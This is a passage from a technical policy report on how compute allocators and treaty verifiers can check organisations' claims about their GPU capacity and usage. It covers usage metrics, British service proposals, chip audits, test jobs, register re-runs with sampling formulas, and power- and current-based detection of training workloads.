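| Share of the award that did computation | 400,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | 40% |
| Isambard-AI bill, if GPUs set the charge | 900,000 ÷ 4 | 225,000 of 250,000 node hours |

The rules that expire hours apply only to the 100,000 hours that the team never reserved. The chips did no computation for the equivalent of another 500,000 hours, which would trigger none of the services' rules. A reviewer at DiRAC would see 90% usage, well above the 80% threshold.

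The outcome also depends on when the team reserved its hours. If it reserved 225,000 of the 250,000 hours available each quarter, DiRAC would never email it. If it reserved 150,000 in the first quarter and 250,000 in each of the others, the yearly total would be the same, but it would have reserved only 60% of the hours available in the first quarter. The table shows what would happen under each rule at the end of that quarter.

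| Rule | Hours lost after the first quarter | Most the team can use over the year |
|---|---|---|
| DiRAC | 100,000, plus an email | 900,000 |
| DiRAC with Basden's carry-over | 50,000, plus an email | 950,000 |
| NERSC, if the team planned an even spread | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Isambard-AI, with no quarterly minimum | None | 1,000,000 |

An allocator can't conclude from the team's 44% SM activity that it needed only 400,000 GPU-hours, because no team could have used all of the lost time. The Princeton research cluster averaged 29% on the same counter, so this team may be better than most. If an allocator applied DiRAC's 80% threshold to SM activity, it would probably have to investigate nearly every team. Comparing the team with others that run the same kind of job would be fairer.

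### Three proposals for British computing

Zachariadis and colleagues make eight recommendations to Britain's national computing services, three of which concern metering. They want every service to keep a common record of each job, listing the cores, memory, GPUs and time requested and consumed, the queue, the account, the research council and whether the job finished. When a service refuses a request, it would record the reason anonymously. Software would collect the data automatically and replace names with codes before the records leave the site. They suggest trying this on two or three willing systems for six months and then extending it.

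The common record would supply the data for a standard measure, utilisation divided by occupancy, which is the 44% in the example. Under its definition, work delivered can be measured in either arithmetic operations or core-hours. On the single chip described earlier, FLOP utilisation was 12% while the ordinary GPU utilisation counter read 80%. Two facilities could therefore publish very different ratios for identical work unless they agree on one counter.

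The ratio also leaves out hours that a team never reserved. If the team in the example had reserved only 100,000 hours and computed for 90,000 of them, it would have scored 90% while leaving nine-tenths of its award unreserved. Zachariadis and colleagues recommend publishing the ratio alongside the usual occupancy figures and at least one measure of results, which would reveal such a case.

The third proposal would make checking usage after the fact a standard part of allocation. Services would compare the resources each account requested with what it used, and keep a history that would affect its future awards and place in the queue. Accounts that persistently over-requested or under-used resources would face a gentle penalty, while those that forecast accurately would be rewarded. Users could appeal, and newcomers would have a grace period because they can't yet estimate their needs.

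The proposal has no scale of penalties. NERSC's formula shows what a graduated one could look like, because a team that misses its plan by twice as much loses twice as much. DiRAC's review instead has a cutoff, so a large project gets an email at 79% but not at 81%. Appeals matter more when a penalty depends on a cutoff, because a few days of machine failure could decide which side a project falls on.

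Zachariadis and colleagues estimate, as a first figure for discussion, that the common record would cost £140,000, the standard measure £50,000 and the verification scheme £90,000. Even if the £280,000 total were several times too low, it would be small beside the more than £350 million that the government plans to have invested in Isambard-AI and its sister machine Dawn by 2030. The penalties are the least tested part of the proposal because the simulations left them out.

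### Seven organisations, ten survey responses and no job logs

The evidence for these proposals is mostly testimony. Between February and June 2026, Zachariadis and colleagues interviewed staff from seven organisations. Five run or coordinate computing services: a university cluster at Queen Mary University of London, IRIS, DiRAC, the environmental data service JASMIN and Edinburgh's supercomputing centre EPCC. The other two were UKRI's digital infrastructure programme and the government department then responsible for AIRR. The researchers treated a finding as robust only if it came up at several organisations with different interests.

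Interviews like these are good evidence of what a service does. A DiRAC manager knows whether unused hours expire, and the written rules confirm it. The interviews are weaker evidence of how much compute users waste. Operators see the logs, but they also have an interest in getting more staff and better monitoring, and nobody asked ordinary users why they request too much.

Respondents to a survey by Zachariadis and colleagues reported that users routinely overestimate running times. The survey had 16 questions and ten responses, collected through conference QR codes, LinkedIn and personal contacts. Six respondents were system administrators, facility managers or research software engineers, and four were from funders, policy bodies or institutions. The sample wasn't random, so it can't be used to estimate what percentage of people in these roles would agree. Even if it had been random and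 all ten had agreed, the true share could still be as low as about 74% at the usual 95% confidence level. The researchers call the survey exploratory.

Job logs would have settled much of this, so the researchers asked operators for records of past requests, running times and scheduling decisions, with users' identities disguised, and for anonymized reasons for rejected requests. No operator supplied this data in time for the simulations, because of privacy concerns, administration and the effort involved. Some of the researchers' requests for data were still pending when the report appeared.

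Some of the records exist, since DiRAC couldn't send its quarterly emails without them. At least some of the difficulty is therefore in sharing data, although interviewees also admitted that they "don't measure enough or anything now". An allocator that funds a machine could require access to its logs as a condition of funding. An outside body comparing several services, such as the university research team in this case, has no such power.

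### Compute that the applicant holds elsewhere

All these meters record only what happens on the allocator's machines. The holder in the first section, which hid 2,796 free chips and asked for another 2,796, could reserve all 6,039,360 GPU-hours of its award and run a real training job on them from the first day to the last. Every measure would look good, and DiRAC, IRIS and NERSC would all have grounds to give it more next time, even though its hidden chips sat idle in a building whose logs the allocator never sees.

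An award holder could use its full allocation without having any additional jobs to run. It could move a job from its own chips to the public machine, then leave those chips idle or rent them out. The allocator's records would show useful computation, and the job's results would be genuine. Checking usage afterward can show that a team was able to use the compute, but not that it lacked compute of its own.

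Services can close part of this gap by sharing records. According to IRIS's *Resource Scrutiny & Allocation Process (RSAP)*, IRIS may ask two closely related projects for a statement showing that their requests don't overlap. EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing body, manages allocations across several systems on one platform, so its operators can more easily notice a team with awards on more than one. The common job record could help British services do this too, but only if they all use the same code for each team. If each site creates its own codes to protect privacy, a team with three awards will appear in the record as three separate teams.

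Even a complete national record would leave out a company's own cluster and the machines it rents from commercial clouds. The allocator would have to ask the company for the logs from those machines, and the company could edit them first.

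## Checking a holder's records by accounting, sampling and test runs

A company that edits its logs still has to make them match the chips in its buildings, the invoices it has paid and the models it has trained, and an allocator can check this without running the machines itself. The allocator needs to know that the spare chips a holder offers exist, work and are free, or, if an applicant says it has none to spare, how it has been using its chips.

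### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that none can be removed unnoticed. Governments could start such visits immediately if the data centres let the inspectors in. A simpler check could be enough for an allocator. The holder with 16,384 GPUs might list the serial numbers of its 2,048 eight-GPU nodes, and an inspector could compare a random sample of the list with the racks.

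Sampling the list won't find chips that an applicant has left off it. To find those, the allocator has to start from records that somebody else keeps. Baker and colleagues suggest using information from data-centre suppliers and financial audits that check whether an organisation's cash flows add up. If a company paid for 16,384 chips and lists 13,588, it has to explain the other 2,796. At $30,000 each, a 2023 price that Baker and colleagues use, those chips cost about $84 million, a sum that is hard to hide from an accountant. The company may have an innocent explanation, such as that the chips are in a warehouse waiting for power.

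Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement to stronger methods, because the other side in a treaty could forge the documents. Audits should work better for an allocator than for a treaty inspector, because a company that forged invoices to win subsidised compute would also be deceiving its own auditors and the tax authorities. Keeping 2,796 idle chips powered and cooled also takes staff, and the allocator can ask them what the chips are for.

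Hardware attestation can confirm remotely that the listed chips are real. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip. The allocator sends a new random number, so the holder can't reuse an old reply, and the chip returns it with a digital signature and details such as its identity. According to Baker and colleagues, this requires a key that the owner can neither read nor overwrite, and secure boot, which lets the chip start only with approved system software. Chips in a warehouse have no power and can't reply, so attestation would have excluded the racks that Amazon put into storage.

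A valid signature doesn't show that the chip is free or that it shares a fast network with the others. The signature is also only as trustworthy as the chip's security. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have broken security features made by leading companies. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in Intel and AMD products of this kind.

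That record matters most for treaties, where the party trying to cheat may be a government. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, distinguishes commercial, non-state and government adversaries and argues that hardware needs to make tampering evident, which is easier than making it impossible. This standard should be enough for most allocators, because a company would take a large risk by breaking into its own chips to win a few months of compute.

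### A test job on the whole block

The most direct way to check for spare capacity is to run a job that uses it. The allocator sends a program that needs every claimed chip at once, chooses the start time, and includes a random number so that the holder can't work out the answer beforehand. It then compares the program's speed with its speed on a block of chips that the allocator knows works properly. The program should make the chips exchange results constantly, as they do in training, so that it runs slower if the chips are scattered or a link is slow.

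Suppose the holder claims 4,096 spare chips and the allocator tests all of them for four hours. The test uses 16,384 GPU-hours, about 0.2% of the 8,847,360 on offer, and reveals the 300 broken chips. It doesn't reveal that the holder has promised 1,000 chips to a customer from day 30, because those chips are idle and working when the test runs.

Passing the test shows only that the holder could clear the chips for four hours. At Alibaba, low-priority jobs leave within a minute when a GPU's owner wants it back, so a similar holder could empty thousands of chips for a test and refill them afterwards. The allocator can reduce this risk by making the test the first day of the real job. If the block is sound, the holder has to keep everyone else off the chips from then on, and the test hours produce useful work. The allocator should also allow a second attempt, since one chip among thousands may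 fail by chance.

Allocators that run their tests at the same time can also catch a holder that promises the same chips twice. Suppose the holder offers its 3,796 working chips to two allocators, each of which needs 3,072. Passing both tests at once would take 6,144 chips, 2,348 more than the holder has, so at least one test would fail. The allocators only have to agree on a start time and keep it from the holder, and they don't have to share their applicants' details.

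Comparing signed chip identities is a cheaper way to find double promises because it needs no test job. Each allocator records which chips it has accepted and for which dates, and the allocators compare their lists. A chip that appears on two lists for the same week has been promised twice. Neither method covers a private customer outside the scheme, such as the one waiting for 1,000 chips from day 30. To find that promise, the allocator has to see the holder's contracts and future reservations, or make the holder sign a statement that nobody else has a claim on the chips. The statement doesn't prevent a false promise, but it gives the allocator grounds for a penalty.

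### The register and the leftover hours

A test job is little use against an applicant that says all its chips are busy, because the applicant can decline to interrupt its work. The allocator can check the work itself through compute accounting. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI developers keep records of their training runs detailed enough for a verifier to re-run parts of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and the work of Baker and colleagues both build on that proposal. It has four steps:

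1. The verifier counts the chips and multiplies by the hours in the period, which gives the total supply.
2. The prover keeps a register of every job and the chip-hours it took. For a training run, the register holds the data, the settings, the random starting values and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way.
3. The verifier picks random segments between two neighbouring checkpoints and re-runs them in a data centre that both sides trust. If the re-run starts from the earlier checkpoint and arrives at the later one, the record of that segment is correct.
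4. The verifier subtracts the confirmed work from the total supply and looks at what is left.

Non-AI jobs can go through the same procedure. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running a physics simulation between two saved states, or re-running a random sample of the items in a drug-screening job. This matters for a public programme, whose applicants may run more simulations than AI jobs.

Parties proving treaty compliance and applicants for more compute both want their records to show few unused compute hours, so both gain by listing more work than they did. Baker and colleagues call this inflating compute use, and the checks designed to catch it under treaties also work for an allocator.

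Suppose the holder with 16,384 GPUs applies for more compute at the end of its 90 days, and the allocator asks for its register. The total supply was 16,384 × 90 × 24 = 35,389,440 GPU-hours. In the true register, 12,288 chips did the holder's own work throughout, 2,796 were idle throughout, and 300 were broken. The other 1,000 were idle for the first 30 days and worked for the customer from day 31.

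| Entry | True register (GPU-hours) | False register (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Holder's own jobs | 26,542,080 | 33,301,440 |
| Customer's jobs | 1,440,000 | 1,440,000 |
| Broken chips | 648,000 | 648,000 |
| Idle | 6,759,360 | 0 |
| Total | 35,389,440 | 35,389,440 |

The holder can't leave the idle hours out of the register, because its total would no longer match the number of chips. It has to enter 6,759,360 hours of work that its chips didn't do, and the allocator can test each false entry.

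Accounting shows only past use. An applicant whose chips were 19% idle last quarter may have a large project starting next week, so the idle hours justify asking questions but don't prove that it needs no more compute.

### How many entries to re-run

An allocator can't re-run 33 million GPU-hours of work, but it doesn't have to. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the standard formula for random checks. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

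1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose 5% of the recorded hours are false, which here means 1,769,472 GPU-hours. One random check misses them 95% of the time. The chance that 59 checks all miss is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%, so the allocator finds at least one false entry about 95% of the time.

| Share of hours that is false | GPU-hours | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance that all of them miss |
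|---|---|---|---|
| 19.1% (all the idle hours) | 6,759,360 | 15 | 4.2% |
| 5% | 1,769,472 | 59 | 4.8% |
| 1% | 353,894 | 299 | 5.0% |
| 0.1% | 35,389 | 2,995 | 5.0% |

The number of re-runs needed depends on the false share, not the size of the cluster, so 59 would also be enough for a register ten times as long. The number rises steeply as the false share shrinks, but this is acceptable for an allocator, which loses little if it misses a false claim of 35,000 GPU-hours.

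The allocator has to weight the sample by GPU-hours. It picks 59 random GPU-hours from the register and re-runs the part of the job each belongs to, so a job that took 800,000 hours is far more likely to come up than one that took ten. If it instead picked 59 random jobs from a list of 10,000, and all the false hours were in a single large job, it would have only a 0.59% chance of picking that job.

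These figures assume that a re-run always exposes a false record. If it does so only half the time, 59 re-runs miss every false record 22% of the time, and the allocator needs 119 to bring that chance below 5%. Baker and colleagues say that researchers have run only limited experiments on these methods, so some false records may pass. They suggest further tests, such as having the verifier set the order of the training data and looking for entries that nearly copy one another. An applicant could also list genuine work that it did on a public machine as work done on its own chips. The allocator can catch this by comparing the register with its own logs.

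Honest records can also fail to match a re-run. Computers round numbers as they add them, and the order in which thousands of chips combine their results can change the rounding. If 1% of honest segments failed to match for such reasons, an honest applicant would have a 45% chance of at least one mismatch in 59 segments. Cankaya proposes recording everything that affects the rounding, including the chip model, the software versions, how the job was split up and how many requests the chips processed together, so that a verifier could reproduce the original arithmetic exactly. The evidence is a proof of concept on a small language model, and Cankaya hasn't optimised the method for speed. Until such methods mature, verifiers should repeat the re-run and question the applicant about a mismatch before making any accusation.

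The re-runs use a modest amount of compute. If each one repeats an hour of a 3,072-GPU job, 59 of them take 181,248 GPU-hours, or 0.5% of the register. They also need a trusted cluster to run on. One with 256 GPUs would take 12 hours per segment and 29.5 days for all 59, assuming the job would fit on a cluster that small. An allocator that already runs a large public machine could do this more easily than one that would have to build a cluster.

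### From declared work to chip-hours

A re-run that only compares results can confirm that a job happened but not that it took as long as the register states. The holder in the example could list only genuine jobs and overstate the hours of each by a quarter. Every result would match, and the 6,759,360 idle hours would be recorded as running time.

Baker and colleagues deal with this by estimating how many hours the declared work should have taken:

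expected chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (most operations a chip can do in an hour × FLOP utilisation)

Suppose each chip can do at most 10^15 operations a second, or 3.6 × 10^18 an hour. The holder's real work took 26,542,080 GPU-hours at 40% FLOP utilisation, for a total of about 3.82 × 10^25 operations. The allocator can confirm the number of operations but has to estimate the utilisation, and the number of GPU-hours it expects depends on that estimate.

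| Assumed FLOP utilisation | Expected GPU-hours for the same work |
|---|---|
| 45% | 23,592,960 |
| 40% | 26,542,080 |
| 35% | 30,333,806 |
| 32% | 33,177,600 |

An allocator that knew only that utilisation was between 35% and 45% would be uncertain about 6.7 million GPU-hours, almost exactly the amount the holder is hiding. The false register implies that the work ran at 31.9% utilisation, which does not look suspicious. Baker and colleagues say utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software, and that training commonly reaches about 50%. An allocator can narrow the range by comparing the job with similar ones or by modelling how it uses the chips, but Baker and colleagues expect that significant error bars may remain.

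A treaty verifier can err towards assuming high utilisation, which leaves a cheat fewer hours to hide, but then honest, inefficient provers can't account for all their time. Baker and colleagues suggest giving those provers technical help to reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation. For an allocator, that help would be more useful than the accounting. If the applicant really did run at 32%, raising its utilisation to 40% would free about as many hours as it would have been hiding if it had lied. In either case, the applicant could get millions of GPU-hours from the machines it already has, although better software may take months to write.

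Timing the re-runs gives a tighter estimate when the allocator has the same model of chip. In the false register, each recorded hour of work would re-run in about 48 minutes. The comparison is fair only if the trusted cluster is large enough to reproduce the original job's network delays, because a segment that ran on 3,072 chips may run faster per chip on 256. Baker and colleagues describe versions of the method that use power readings and similar measurements instead of the utilisation estimate.

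### Proving that a chip is idle

Some researchers have tried to show through software alone that a chip is running nothing except the verifier's test. A model needs memory to run, so the verifier fills the chip's memory with random data, which the chip can't compress. The verifier then asks for randomly chosen pieces and times the answers. If every piece comes back correctly and promptly, the chip had no memory left for anything else.

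The timing matters because a server could otherwise keep the data on another machine and fetch it when asked. Cankaya estimates that a read from a server's own memory takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while a request to another server on a fast network takes 1,000 to 2,000. If the chip generates the random data from a short recipe, regenerating the data must also take longer than the deadline allows. Cankaya estimates that filling all the working memory in a pod, a group of closely linked servers, would take tens of minutes. Filling the servers' storage drives as well would take hours.

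Much of this is unproved. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing probe on the network can tell the contents of one server's memory from another's. The engineering company Amodo Design's experiments on wiping memory are at an early stage. It is also unclear how much spare storage a server might have that the test doesn't reach.

It is harder to show that a busy chip is doing only one approved job, because the job itself needs memory. In theory, the verifier could supply a scrambled version of the job whose working data is useless for any other purpose. But the cryptography would slow the work enormously, and researchers have sketched the scheme but not proved it secure.

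Even a working proof of idleness would add little for an allocator that can run a test job. The holder would have to stop everything on the chips while their memory filled, so it could make busy chips pass as idle by pausing a customer's jobs for that hour. A test job also shows whether the chips compute correctly, which the proof would not. Applicants that hide idle chips have no reason to take part, since the proof would reveal them. The method fits a narrower case, in which a company has agreed to keep certain chips switched on but unused, perhaps as a reserve, and the allocator wants to check that they stay unused.

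### What the applicant would have to reveal

A register detailed enough for a checker to re-run the workloads contains the model, the training data and the code, which may be everything of value that a startup owns. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats access to code as a major drawback of re-running, even in a data centre designed to keep the material secret. For a company that serves customers, the register would also have to include a sample of their requests. Applicants can withdraw, so a check that requires too much disclosure may drive away honest teams with valuable models and leave only applicants with nothing to protect.

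The risk depends on who does the checking. Britain's AIRR open access call uses other applicants as reviewers, some of whom may be competitors, so somebody else would have to do any re-running. The NAIRR Pilot required its projects to publish their results, so its teams would have had less to lose from such checks.

Baker and colleagues propose keeping the material in a trusted cluster that neither side fully controls. The verifier would supply and secure the machines, and the prover would watch the connections to make sure that only the expected answer, such as a pass or a fail, came out.

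Cankaya's design for a treaty between rival states goes further and keeps all confidential data inside the prover's own facility. Devices on the network record what enters and leaves the AI servers, and only hashes of these records go to the verifier. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if anyone alters the data and can't be turned back into it. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the prover puts the matching records into an isolated room on its site. Three sets of computers there re-run the work, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. A result leaves the room only if all three agree.

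Allocators don't need most of this. Cankaya argues that totals, such as the operations in a training run or the share of compute that goes to training, aren't enough for a treaty, because the parties need to know what each model did. An allocator mostly wants the totals, and the expensive secrecy measures protect information it has no reason to request.

An allocator could usefully adopt the hashes alone, requiring a company to send a hash of its scheduler log every day, starting months before it may apply. If the company changed an entry before handing over the log, the hash would no longer match. A company could still write false entries on the day, but it would have to plan the deception long in advance and keep it consistent with the other evidence. The company would reveal none of the log's contents until an audit, and even then it would show job sizes and times but no code.

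Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the trusted machines. They let a party show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private data in it. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 59 proofs would take about 13 hours on one GPU, which would be manageable for an allocator. But zkLLM covers only the use of a finished model, not training, and the tested model is small by frontier standards. Such systems hide the model's parameters but usually not its design.

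### Which methods are ready

The table's ratings for the register, compute accounting and re-running come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and the rest come from Ansari. All are the authors' judgements. The treaty ratings assume the inspected party is a government, so an allocator might be able to use simpler versions of these checks sooner.

| Method | Readiness | What it could tell an allocator |
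|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Deployable now | Chip-hours the applicant rented from that company |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Whether one applicant rents under several names |
| Register of chip use | Under a year | What the applicant says its own chips did |
| Compute accounting | Under a year, medium feasibility | Whether the entries cover all the hours |
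| Partial re-running in a trusted data centre | One to five years, medium feasibility | Whether the sampled entries are true |
| Tamper-resistant counters inside chips | Needs research | Operations the chips performed |

Billing records are the most useful records to check today because the applicant doesn't write them. Cloud companies already log the type of chip, the hours and the network layout so that they can charge customers, and an allocator could ask applicants for permission to get those records directly from the provider. Ansari points out that each company's records cover only its own service. They don't cover chips that an applicant owns, and no one adds up what a customer rents from several providers.

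Secure operation counters are the furthest from being usable. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari considers those counters the weakest option against a holder determined to cheat, because they were designed for finding faults and software can access them. Existing chips wouldn't have secure versions, and Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them and that the new chips would take another four years to become common enough.

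There is little sign that allocators use the more technical checks. The application rules described earlier, for AIRR, Canada's competition and the NAIRR Pilot, depend on what applicants write about compute they hold elsewhere. Ansari finds that regulators in the European Union, the United States and Britain have also relied on developers' own figures for training compute, and that none has set up an independent technical way to verify them. The closest working example Baker and colleagues give is a pilot in which Britain's AI Security Institute used security features built into chips to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot shows that an outside body and an AI company can share hardware without revealing secrets to each other, but it tested a model's safety, not a claim about capacity. Cloud companies may check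 one another's claims in private before they lease a large block of compute.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants the US government to speed up this work. Its 2026 recommendations include a government-industry consortium to build prototypes; hardware testbeds open to government, companies and non-profits; prize competitions; and a data centre where every claim about how the chips are used could be verified. IFP wants governments to be able to manage the pace of automated AI research, and its argument doesn't cover allocation. A public allocator could still benefit from a testbed, or offer its own machine as one, since its users already accept that the operator logs their jobs.

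Cost will probably decide how many of these checks allocators adopt. Cankaya thinks that a treaty system must cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, for governments and companies to accept it. At $30,000 a chip, the 16,384-GPU holder's hardware cost about $492 million, so these targets would limit the system's cost to $49 million, and ideally to $4.9 million. If a GPU-hour is worth $2, the holder could gain about $12 million of compute by hiding its 2,796 idle chips for 6,039,360 GPU-hours. A $49 million system would cost about four times that amount, and the allocator would face a similar bill for every other large applicant. Re-running 59 segments would use about $360,000 of compute, and the allocator could do this only for applicants whose purchase records or bills contain discrepancies.

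## Measuring power, current and network traffic

Registers, logs and re-runs all start from records that the holder wrote, but chips also produce physical signals. They use electricity, draw current in patterns that depend on the program, send data over cables and heat the building. Researchers published several experiments on these signals in 2026, mostly with treaties in mind. An allocator needs to know whether a block offered as spare is idle, and whether a busy block is doing the work its owner declared. Some methods work well for one of these checks and barely help with the other.

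### Why a busy chip draws more power

A chip's transistors use energy each time they switch, and a chip that computes switches far more of them every second than one that waits. It also draws some power whenever it is on, partly because current leaks through the transistors. Power therefore has two parts:

P = r × F + P₀

- P is the chip's power in watts.
- F is the number of operations it does each second.
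- r is the energy each operation uses.
- P₀ is the overhead, the power the chip draws while it does no operations.

If each operation uses one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), a chip that does 300 trillion operations a second draws 300 watts on top of its overhead.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the overhead of an Nvidia A100 in several idle states. Their *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that an A100 draws about 370 watts at full load. Neither study measured a whole building, so the last column below assumes that cooling, power conversion and other equipment add 30%.

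| State of the chips | One GPU | 4,096 GPUs | 4,096 GPUs plus 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, no program open | 62.9 W | 258 kW | 335 kW |
| Program and data loaded, not computing (lowest reading) | 73.4 W | 301 kW | 391 kW |
| Just after heavy work | 96.2 W | 394 kW | 512 kW |
| Full load | 370 W | 1,516 kW | 1,970 kW |

A block of 4,096 idle chips with programs loaded would use about 1.6 megawatts less than the same block at full load, or 3,400 megawatt-hours less over 90 days. An ordinary electricity meter could easily register that difference. Newer chips draw more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the power draw of a site with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100s at about 10 megawatts, which implies about 4.1 megawatts for 4,096 of them.

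To show that chips are free, the meter has to be in the right place. Suppose the holder's 16,384 chips share one meter. On these figures, the site uses 7.9 megawatts with every chip at full load and 6.3 megawatts with 4,096 of them idle. It also uses 6.3 megawatts if all the chips run a lighter program at 296 watts each, so the site's total can't confirm that a quarter of them are free.

A meter on the block alone is better, but an idle chip can draw anything from 62.9 to 96.2 watts. An allocator that accepted any average in that range could miss about 440 chips at full load if the rest of the block was idling at the low end. Meters on each eight-GPU node would expose them, because seven chips idling at the low end and one busy chip draw 810 watts, while eight idle chips draw at most 770. These sums count only the GPUs, and the power drawn by other parts of each node would make the difference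 harder to detect.

Node meters would be most useful between a test job and the real job, which may start weeks later. The test gives a full-load reading for that exact block, and the meters show whether anybody uses the chips in the meantime.

An applicant that falsely says its machines were busy has to explain why it used so little power. The false register in the previous section listed 6,759,360 GPU-hours of work that never ran. Based on the A100 figures, that work would have used about 2,000 megawatt-hours in the chips alone, roughly 16% of the energy the whole register implies. The utility's bill would show the shortfall, though the applicant could reply that its jobs drew little power.

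### How much work a power reading leaves open

Converting watts into an amount of work is harder because the energy per operation varies. On the A100, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mostly on how many bits the chip used for each number. Even at 16 bits, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

Kimpson and colleagues express the resulting uncertainty as β (beta), the most hidden work that a power reading can't rule out. They measure it as a share of what the machine could do in the same period using the declared number format. Hidden work has to fit within the energy the verifier can't account for, and within the time the declared work leaves free. So β is the smaller of these two limits:

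- energy limit: h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + w
- time limit: (1 − h) × γ

The symbols and the A100 values are:

- h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses.
- r_high and r_low are the most and least energy an operation of declared work might use, 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules.
- r_hidden is the least energy an operation of hidden work might use, 0.51 picojoules.
- w is the allowance for uncertain overhead, 0.26.
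- γ (gamma) is how many times faster hidden work could run in another number format, here 2.

The worst case comes at h = 0.42, where the energy limit (0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51 + 0.26) and the time limit (0.58 × 2) both equal 1.16. A verifier that knows only the power and the number format therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared-format capacity. This bound assumes that everything favours the cheat at once. The researchers also compared pairs of runs that used equal energy, one honest and one with hidden work, and the hidden work reached 41%, so the true worst case on this chip lies between the two figures.

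Extra information narrows the bound, and each row below keeps the conditions above it.

| What the verifier also knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| Only the power and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Energy used when it re-runs the declared work, at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work would resemble a real language model | 0.071 |
| The chips have a program loaded throughout | 0.059 |

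The drop in β to 0.34 depends on knowing the clock speed, which no verifier can yet observe reliably from outside the chip. Without the clock speed, β stays near 1. The next drop depends on an assumption about what a cheater would want to run.

On the A100, power is much better evidence that a block is doing almost nothing than of what a busy block is doing. When an allocator checks a claim that a block is idle, the declared work is zero, so only the overhead term remains and β is 0.26. That figure assumes the hidden work could use the lowest-energy operations the chip can do, which multiply zeros and compute nothing useful. If the hidden work had to resemble the language model the researchers tested, the same formula gives about 0.05. The measurements came from the chip's own energy counter, and an outside meter would add its own errors.

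### Finding training in a site's power supply

Power also varies from moment to moment, in a pattern that depends on the kind of work. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, and their power use falls by around 30% during each exchange. Chips that answer customers' requests don't follow a shared cycle like this.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes a method for finding this rhythm from a meter on the whole site:

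1. The verifier records the site's power for five minutes.
2. It splits the recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and works out how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
3. A search program finds the frequency that stands out most from piece to piece. It lets the frequency drift, because the rhythm of a real run speeds up and slows down, but penalises large jumps. Sonar operators use the same technique to follow a faint sound.
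4. The verifier declares that training is running if the result scores higher than 99% of recordings without a large training run.

Kimpson and colleagues tested this method on simulated sites where a large training run replaced the declared inference, and it detected at least 96% of the runs. A simpler test that looked for one fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, so monthly electricity bills can't be used for this test.

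They also simulated eight ways an operator might disguise a run. Only one defeated the method often, and its strongest form hid the run in 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the verifier still caught 87% of the runs that used it. In a small trial, this disguise needed 93% more compute to train a model to the same standard. The model had only 30 million parameters, so the extra compute needed at frontier scale is unknown.

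All these detection rates come from simulation. The simulated training follows published measurements, but the researchers built the simulated inference themselves and didn't check it against a real site. Ansari noted in April 2026 that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power. The 1% rate used here applies to simulated sites, so there is still no published rate for real ones.

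Other regular work, such as running a finished model over a large batch of data, could also trigger the detector. The researchers left out programs that imitate training without training anything, because a party hiding a run gains nothing by imitating one. An applicant that wants to look busy does gain by it, so that case matters most to an allocator. The method can support an applicant's claim to have a large synchronised job, but not that the job is worth running. A site without the rhythm may be idle or serving customers, and only its average power would help tell which.

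### Sensors on a single GPU

A sensor on one GPU's power cable gives much finer detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a coil around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models, each running inference and three kinds of training, and of 25 non-AI workloads.

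They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to decide whether a recording showed AI work and, if so, whether it was training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. Training is easiest to recognise by a brief drop in current each round, when the chip updates the model. The current drops because the speed of the chip's memory limits that step.

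Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. An extra rule that looked for the brief drop raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%.

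These results provide little information about idle chips. The researchers counted an idle GPU as one of the 25 non-AI workloads, so the 97% doesn't show how often the classifier would confuse an idle chip with one running a simulation. The coil also responds only to changes in current, so it can't replace a power meter.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether a chip is doing what its operator declared, which is closer to an allocator's problem. The experiment used the same model of GPU and a similar coil, took about 200,000 readings a second, and covered 62 runs and 23.4 hours. Every AI job used a small language model with 168 million parameters.

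| Work on the GPU | Hours recorded | Status in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 8.8 | Declared |
| Generating text (decode) | 1.2 | Declared |
| Reading prompts (prefill) | 0.2 | Declared |
| Training without disguise | 5.5 | Prohibited |
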